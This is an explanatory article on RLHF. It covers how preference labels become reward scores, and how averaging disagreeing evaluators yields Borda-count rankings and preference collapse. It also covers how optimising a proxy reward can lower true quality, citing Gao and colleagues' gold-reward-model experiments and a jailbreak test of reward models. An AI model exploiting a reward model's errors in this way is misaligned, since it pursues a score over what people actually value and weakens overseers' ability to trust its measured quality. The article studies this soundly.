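# Over-optimisation of a single averaged reward, and training on the mean of several evaluators

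## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, which does not by itself make it a useful assistant. In RLHF, people compare the model's responses, a second model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

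RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often check automatically whether an answer is right. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert explains that preferences are for cases with no right answer. In one of the lecture's examples, two models were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhyming couplets and the other wrote something looser. There is no answer key for deciding which poem is better, so a person has to choose.

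### From a choice to a score

Suppose an evaluator (a person, or a model standing in for one) reads both poems and picks A. This adds one record to the training data, containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Engineers then train a reward model on many such records to give a score r(y) to any response y. They usually build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number.

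The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to both poems' scores does not change the probability. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

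The reward model is trained to lower a cross-entropy loss, which for each record is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Say the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.5. The gap of 0.7 implies a 67% chance that an evaluator picks A. The evaluator did pick A, so the loss is 0.40. It would have been 1.10 if the evaluator had picked B. The training step widens the gap in proportion to the 33% probability that the model had given to B being picked.

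A single label gives no stopping point, because the loss on that record keeps falling as the gap grows. With many evaluators there is one. If a share p of them picks A, and Δ stands for r(A) − r(B), the average loss is

−p·ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − σ(Δ)).

Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when σ(Δ) = p. Solving for the gap gives Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

| Share preferring A | Reward gap r(A) − r(B) |
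|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Most real pairs have only one label, which doesn't show what share of evaluators would choose A. The reward model can still approximate these shares because it is trained on many similar pairs judged by different people. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) state the underlying assumption that each annotator is drawn at random from the population and that the labels correctly reflect the population's preference on average. The same loss also accepts a label between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 when four of five evaluators chose A.

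### Three ways of using the score

The most direct use is reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

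where E[r(y)] is the policy's average reward, π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the charge for moving. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained. Ouyang and colleagues add it expressly against over-optimisation, in which the score goes on rising while the quality it should measure falls.

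This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then rearranges to β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best policy is π*. This policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward.

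For the two poems, inserting the reward gap from the table gives

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to write either poem and 80% of evaluators prefer A, then β = 1 makes A four times as likely as B, which matches the vote. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 16. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, which gives a ratio of four to the twentieth power, or about a trillion to one. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so it may not reach that ratio. Still, when β is small, the optimal model almost always writes the poem that a clear majority prefers, even if the reward model has recorded the 80% accurately.

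Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model's parameters. The model writes n responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This selection still shifts the distribution of responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512. Because the divergence grows logarithmically, moving much further takes many more responses. Coste and colleagues went up to 12,500 per prompt, for a divergence of roughly 8.4. Generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips.

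Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. The awkward term with Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, leaving a loss that involves only the policy and its starting model:

−ln σ( β·ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β·ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

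One DPO step on the goldfish record pushes the probability of A up and that of B down, and it pushes harder if the policy's implied scores currently rank B first. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO still has a reward, but it is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL penalty carry over.

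### Collecting the labels

Developers have no standard way of asking evaluators for judgements. Stiennon and colleagues asked evaluators to compare two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, so one person's ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Five-point scales with a tie in the middle are common, and some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, to force a choice.

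Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce the graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Liu and colleagues report that evaluators for Meta's Llama 3 models marked four strengths of preference, and that the developers then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

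The alternative to comparing responses is rating each one alone. *HelpSteer* (2023) argues for its own rating scheme on the grounds that ratings scale better, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Developers have mostly preferred comparisons because they believe people make them more reliably. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested that belief by having 33 annotators judge the same 720 items both ways, with two annotators per item. The two picked the same response, or both saw no difference, on 59% of items when comparing and 54% when their preferences were inferred from their separate ratings. After correction for chance, agreement was nearly the same in both formats. The same annotator's verdicts under the two formats matched only 60% of the time. The annotators were on one graduate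 course and had deliberately loose instructions, so professional teams may do better.

Some datasets collect several judgements per pair of responses. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of about 40,000 pairs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) obtained three to five judgements of each pair on a six-level scale. They kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if even those lay more than two levels apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. They kept pairs that averaged to a tie in the public release but did not train the reward model on them. The reward model therefore learns from the mean of several evaluators, but only after the sharpest disagreements have been removed. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that designers could instead pass on the percentage of evaluators who favoured each response, and that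 technical reports often leave such choices partly or wholly unexplained.

### How often evaluators agree

Coste and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that two evaluators who judge the same pair typically agree between 60% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data and 77% among a separate group. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among their evaluators and only 73% among themselves, although they had written the instructions. Agreement in their study ranged from about 65% for the weakest evaluators on the closest comparisons to 85% for the best evaluators on the easiest ones.

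An agreement rate measures how often two people choose the same response, not the share of people who prefer it. If 84% of people favoured the same response in each pair, two people drawn at random would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Real datasets mix near-unanimous pairs with evenly split ones, and the overall agreement rate does not show the mix.

Published agreement figures also depend heavily on what data the developers removed first. Many datasets report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, which they attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering of outliers and disputed pairs. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier dataset in the series, reports 0.71 for helpfulness ratings after similar cleaning. *Diverging Preferences* (2024)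 reanalysed the individual annotations and found 0.39 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.27 in MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. These figures don't all measure the same thing, but filtering probably explains much of the gap.

People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the disagreement between two people would also appear if one person judged the same pairs twice.

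### Why one label per pair is common

Each pair usually gets only one evaluator because of cost. A budget of 30,000 judgements covers 30,000 pairs with one evaluator each, or 6,000 pairs with five. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs several people had judged, taking the most common verdict of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected a single label so that they could get through more comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues likewise had one contractor label most comparisons "for cost reasons".

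Human preference labels are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, and expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches. Comparisons also work best on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a new model needs new labels. Many teams avoid the expense by using another language model as the evaluator. The leading developers have not made public how much they rely on this.

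*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure as pooling the labels, whoever supplies them, fitting one reward model and optimising its single score. Ouyang and colleagues questioned this in 2022, writing that where evaluators disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". They suggested that collecting several labels per example would at least show where the disagreements lie. This raises the questions of what goes wrong when training pushes hard on a single score that represents many people's judgements, and how much of that changes when each label is the mean of several evaluators' judgements rather than one evaluator's judgement.

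## What a single averaged score stands for

Suppose that developers have unlimited labels from a representative set of people, and that the reward model reproduces without error the share of evaluators who make each choice. Any failures then come from how one score combines the judgements of people who disagree, rather than from noise or scarce data. Researchers use "average preference" for at least four different quantities, which favour the same response when evaluators agree but can favour different ones when they disagree.

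### Four averages with one name

Five evaluators compare responses A and B. For four of them, A is worth 1 unit of utility more than B, while for the fifth, B is worth 10 units more than A. Utility is how much a response is worth to a person, and the example assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluators preferring A | 4 of 5 | 80% for A |
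| Mean rating on a 1–5 scale | A: (4·4 + 1)/5; B: (4·3 + 5)/5 | 3.4 each, a tie |
| Mean utility | (4·1 − 10)/5 = −1.2 | B ahead by 1.2 |
| Reward fitted to the shares | ln(0.8/0.2) | A ahead by 1.39 |

The ratings depend on how people use the scale. Suppose the four mild evaluators give A a 4 and B a 3, while the fifth gives A a 1 and B a 5. The fifth evaluator prefers B by 10 units, but a five-point scale can record a difference of at most 4 points. A and B both average 3.4. On a seven-point scale, if the four gave A a 5 and B a 4, and the fifth gave A a 1 and B a 7, B would win by 4.6 to 4.2.

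RLHF and DPO optimise the fitted reward, which in this example depends only on the share of evaluators who prefer A. The reward gap between A and B would still be 1.39 if the fifth evaluator preferred B by a thousand units.

Real people choose less consistently than this, and their inconsistency carries some information. Suppose each evaluator chooses at random according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. Each of the four then picks A 73% of the time, the fifth almost never does, and A wins 58% of all comparisons. The fitted gap shrinks to 0.34 because people waver more over choices that matter less to them. A still comes out ahead, and B would win only if the four preferred A by less than about half a unit.

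### Hidden context and the Borda count

Most prompts have many possible responses, and the fitted reward then need not follow the majority either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which rule it follows. The paper starts from hidden context, which is its term for any information that affects an evaluator's choice but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the evaluator's identity, momentary lapses of judgement and the criterion the evaluator had in mind.

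They prove that Bradley–Terry learning over hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The theorem assumes infinite data, uniformly sampled pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

The proof begins with the slope of the loss, which for each pair is the predicted share minus the true share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out for every response a:

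Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c).

Both sums run over all responses c, p(a, c) is the share of people who prefer a to c, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as one half. The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this proof that also allows non-uniform sampling, in which case the Borda count weights each opponent by how often it appears.

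Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two responses, but with three it can differ from both majority rule and mean utility, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Response a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and response c has a utility of 2 for everyone.

| Response | Mean utility | Share preferring it | Borda count |
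|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.0 | 60% over b, 60% over c | 0.57 |
| b | 2.8 | 40% over a, 90% over c | 0.60 |
| c | 2.0 | 40% over a, 10% over b | 0.33 |

Response a has the highest mean utility, and a majority prefers it to each alternative. But the fitted reward ranks b first, by about 0.15, because b wins so many of its comparisons with c. If developers replace each split vote with its majority label before training, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, according to Halpern and colleagues. That rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, so a comes first.

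Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count amounts to averaging percentiles. For each person, it takes the fraction of alternatives they like less than a given response, then averages that fraction over people. A person's favourite response gets the same top percentile whether they love it or only narrowly prefer it to the alternatives, so strong feelings count for less than they do in mean utility.

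The Borda count favours responses that nobody minds much, even when others have higher mean utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly favours long summaries, one strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. Short and long summaries each have a mean utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, but the Borda count favours medium. If readers choose noisily, medium wins 50.3% of the time against each alternative. If they always choose what they prefer, it wins two thirds of the time.

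Some patterns of preference do not fit any score. Suppose three people rank responses a, b and c. The first ranks them a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Two thirds then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. The responses have equal Borda counts, so the reward model gives them the same score, as if people were evenly split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows.

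The theorem describes an ideal case, because real reward models have limited data and share parameters across prompts, but it held up well in small simulations. In one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the options with the highest expected utility had very high utility for half of the evaluators and none for the other half. The learned scores followed the Borda count and diverged from expected utility. Shirali and colleagues ran DPO with 40 possible responses and three types of user, and the policy settled on the middle of the range, although mean utility was highest towards the two ends.

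Hidden context also mattered in an experiment with language models. Some labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mark the more helpful response, and others mark the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled half of the dataset with GPT-3.5, so that the prompt no longer indicated the criterion, and trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response to the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. They propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number.

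### When the ranking matches mean utility

The three authors illustrate the danger with a realistic version of the four-against-one example, in which a hypothetical chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority gains a little, while low-income students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

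Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their mean utility across all people if individual deviations from that mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild technical condition also holds. Normally distributed deviations with equal spread would qualify, but the Pell Grant example does not, because opinions about the grant information vary far more than opinions about the content that would replace it. The fitted reward is therefore least reliable as a guide to mean utility when some responses are much more divisive than others.

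Developers can't tell from choices alone when this has happened. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for a mean of 1. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for a mean of −1. Half the people in each population choose b, so the data are identical no matter how much developers collect, even though b is better than a on average in the first population and worse in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility result to any continuous model of noisy choice, provided the labels are anonymous.

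They locate the missing information with an approximation. If Δ is the gap in utility between two responses for a random person, then the share choosing the first is roughly

σ(mean of Δ) + ½·σ″(mean of Δ)·(variance of Δ).

DPO in effect keeps only the first term. The second term measures how much people differ, which can't be estimated from anonymous labels. Developers could estimate it if they knew which labels came from the same person.

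Labels that record strength of preference are another way to estimate utility. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that people find it easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak than to give a number, and that many datasets already contain strong-or-weak labels. Developers often discard these labels before training, as the previous section described. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labelers stated how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took 6–10% longer per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted differences in value with 56% less error than one trained on plain choices. However, willingness to pay also reflects how much money a person has.

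It is less clear how often the problem changes a verdict. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and used those preferences to label the HH-RLHF data. A standard reward model trained on the anonymous labels agreed with the mean utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. In this population, the wrong kind of average accounted for about four percentage points of error, and most of DPO's shortfall had other causes.

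### Which comparisons people see, and how they answer

Mean utility depends only on how much people value each response, but the Borda count also depends on which responses developers compare it with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, worth 6, 1 and 4 to one type and 3, 9 and 4 to the other. DPO prefers the second response when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but prefers the first when the third makes up 4%. This change happens even though the users' preferences stay the same, and more data would not prevent it.

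They looked for the same effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center, treating each answer option as a response. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was the second or third choice of each political group. The mean reward favoured "not at all likely". Across 1,519 questions, some change in sampling altered the Borda ranking in 306 and the top option in 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than a quarter of the sampling probability was enough. The researchers had to estimate the rewards from the survey answers with a model of choice, so the accuracy of these counts depends on that model.

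Halpern and colleagues note that a language model can write the same answer in many slightly different ways, so the sampled alternatives are often near-copies. Each paraphrase counts as a separate opponent in the Borda count, so an answer's score can depend on how many versions of its rivals the model happened to produce.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three evaluators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, a, c. Leaving out self-comparisons, a has a Borda count of 80% and b has 70%, so a wins. If the two who favour b then claim to prefer c to a, the count for a falls to 60%. The count for b stays at 70%, because nobody has changed an answer about b, so b wins. A single contractor who labels a small part of the data probably can't achieve much this way, but an organised group might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice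 Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a recent learning method, the Median-of-MLEs, that is approximately strategyproof, meaning that people gain little by answering untruthfully.

### How optimisation enlarges a majority

Training then turns scores into probabilities, and a small β amplifies both the majority behind a score and any error in it. By the formula in the previous section, an 80% share gives odds of about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. The table gives the probability of A for several shares when the starting model is equally likely to write A and B.

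| Share preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | all but one in a million | all but one in a trillion |

A small error in the ranking grows in the same way. In the example with three responses, the fitted reward was wrongly 0.15 higher for b than for a. At β = 0.05, this makes b about 18 times as likely as a.

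In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for cases where the policy almost entirely ignores a minority's preferences. They stress that this happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the policy to give the majority's answer every time. They note that with β = 0.1, a response that more than 70% of people prefer ends up with a probability above 99%, though by the formula a 61.3% majority is enough to reach that probability.

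Their main concern, however, is a different cause of collapse, the starting model. The odds after training are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds from the reward. Suppose the starting model writes A once for every 99 times it writes B. At β = 1, an 80% preference for A raises its probability only to about 4%. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one response in each pair. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because every additional word makes a response less probable. A lower β would let the reward outweigh the starting model, but it would also nearly eliminate the response that the minority prefers. At β = 0.1, the same 80% preference gives A odds of more than 10,000 to 1.

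Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for varied output. The policy then maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y), and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r(y). If the reward model implies an 80% preference for one response over another, this policy produces the preferred response four times as often, whatever the starting model does. Without the KL penalty, however, the language model sometimes wrote nonsense, in one case repeating a single word. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to responses to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. With this version, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, against 2.23 with standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, against 1.16. The text became somewhat less fluent by the usual statistical measure.

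Giving answers in proportion to evaluators' votes is not always desirable. If 80% of evaluators recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that gives the wrong answer 20% of the time is worse than one that has collapsed to always giving the correct one. Collapse is more of a loss when both answers are good and people have different preferences.

Training on a single averaged score also makes a policy hard to reuse for other purposes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a reward that is a weighted sum of several qualities. With a small enough KL penalty, the policy concentrates on the best response under the weights used in training. A user whose own weights favour a different response then does strictly worse than with a system that applies weights only when it selects an answer.

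### How much welfare a single score can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as a ratio they call distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The result depends on s, a measure of how sharply choices follow utility. At s = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time.

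Even with unlimited comparisons, if each person supplies only one, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2)·(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

This comes to 1.08 at s = 1 and 2.53 at s = 5. The proof again uses a small minority with strong preferences and a majority with mild ones. For example, suppose one person in five values a special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other four value it at 0 and the rest at 0.1 each. At s = 5, the minority almost always chooses the special response, and the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time. Every comparison therefore comes out almost exactly even, and no algorithm can identify the special response, even though its mean utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08.

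RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or 6.4 at s = 5, and for large s it is at least about s. Gölz and colleagues show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, attains the minimum. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote, on average, and it does not fit a score. In the Condorcet cycle above, its policy would choose each of the three responses a third of the time.

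With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s. In Gölz and colleagues' example, nearly all comparisons are between a or b and a third response, c, which most people like very much but the starting model almost never writes. The reward model ranks a and b by how often they are preferred to c. It ranks b higher because a tiny group strongly favours b, although a is worth far more on average. The constraint prevents the policy from switching to c, so it chooses b. This example requires comparisons that differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Developers usually collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF is in that case.

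These are all worst cases, and there is much less evidence on typical losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. Under Nash learning for the whole population, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A method that used information about group membership lowered the distortion to 1.08. They also prove that the loss nearly disappears for a group whose members share a favourite response, as long as the KL constraint allows the policy to choose it.

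### The case for averaging

A system that cannot tell its users apart has to treat them all alike. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each valuing their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy, however it mixes the responses, achieves a mean utility of one half, while a policy that can depend on the user's type achieves 1. A better way of combining the votes would not close this gap, because it comes from using one policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable even where personalisation is possible, for instance when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

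If a single policy has to choose for everyone, there is a strong technical argument for using mean utility. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so each person's zero point is arbitrary. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's utilities gives a ranking that does not depend on these zero points. The rival rule of helping whoever is worst off does depend on them. Suppose one person values A at 3 and B at 1, and another values A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest value is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to both of the second person's values does not change that person's choices, but the lowest values are now 3 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. The mean favours A both times. Equal weights are the natural default, although Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

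To conclude that one person's 10 outweighs four people's 1s, someone still has to decide that their units are comparable, and people's choices between responses do not show whether they are. Mean utility also gives great influence to the people who feel most strongly, or say they do. Siththaranjan and colleagues think it could be "quite dangerous" to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

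A defence of mean utility does not justify standard RLHF, which ranks responses by Borda count instead. Borda count has the merit of limiting how much any one person can sway the result, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring compromise responses to which no group strongly objects. They also note the classic criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

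## Why optimising an estimated score can lower the true one

A real reward model learns from a limited number of labels, so it only approximates people's judgements. Its score for a response is X̂ = X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is the error. Training raises X̂, the proxy reward. In the mildest case, the error averages zero for every response, so the reward model is not biased for or against any of them.

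### The optimizer's curse

Picking the response with the highest score introduces a bias. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model happened to overrate it, so overrated responses win more often than underrated ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this affects any decision based on estimates. On average, the option that looks best turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

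Suppose a reward model scores three responses that all have a true reward of 0, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The top score averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 responses it averages about 2, according to the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with 1,000 it averages 3.2. Scoring more responses therefore raises the top score even when none of them is truly better. The top score overstates the true reward by less when the responses really do differ in value. Smith and Winkler's simulated figures still showed this pattern after their 2007 correction.

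### How much of a high score is real

Responses usually do differ in quality, and a high score is then partly quality and partly luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the split:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The left-hand side is the average true reward of responses with the score x̂. The formula is exact if X and Z are independent and normally distributed. If both have a variance of 1, the fraction at the end is one half, so responses that score 2 above average have a true reward only 1 above average, in expectation. If the error variance Var(Z) rises to 3, the expected true gain for the same score falls to 0.5. Anything that shrinks Var(Z), such as averaging several evaluators' labels, makes a high score more trustworthy.

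The table applies the formula to best-of-n sampling when both variances are 1 and both means are 0.

| Responses sampled | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward | True reward if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between the score and the true reward keeps widening, but the true reward never falls. With this kind of error, only half of the apparent improvement is real, yet more optimisation still helps.

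Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayes' rule, which pulls high scores towards the average. If all scores are equally uncertain, the ranking stays the same. In training with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. The ranking can change when some scores are less certain than others. Suppose true rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 1 has a corrected score of 1.25, so it loses to a response that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25, whose corrected score is 1.6.

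Even if the distributions are not normal, selecting high scores does no harm as long as the error is independent of the true reward. A better response is then at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, so selection may not improve on the average response, but it cannot do worse. If optimisation makes a policy worse than the model it started from, the error must depend in some way on the response's properties.

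### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how the true reward changes as optimisation continues. Doing this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and set aside a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

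The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(a − b·ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The coefficients a and b differ by method and reward model, and b is unrelated to the penalty β. In best-of-n sampling, the gain is at first roughly proportional to d, peaks at d = a/(2b), and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once the gain has returned to zero, further optimisation lowers the gold score below the starting model's under both formulas.

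Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt. It still fit the data when they tested it with up to 60,000.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected.

| Responses sampled | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
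| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Out of ten responses, the proxy scored the standard answer highest, but out of a hundred it gave a much higher score to a tornado full of sharp debris. The gold model's scores are also debatable, since it rated the pothole slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts also vary much more than the averages the curves describe.

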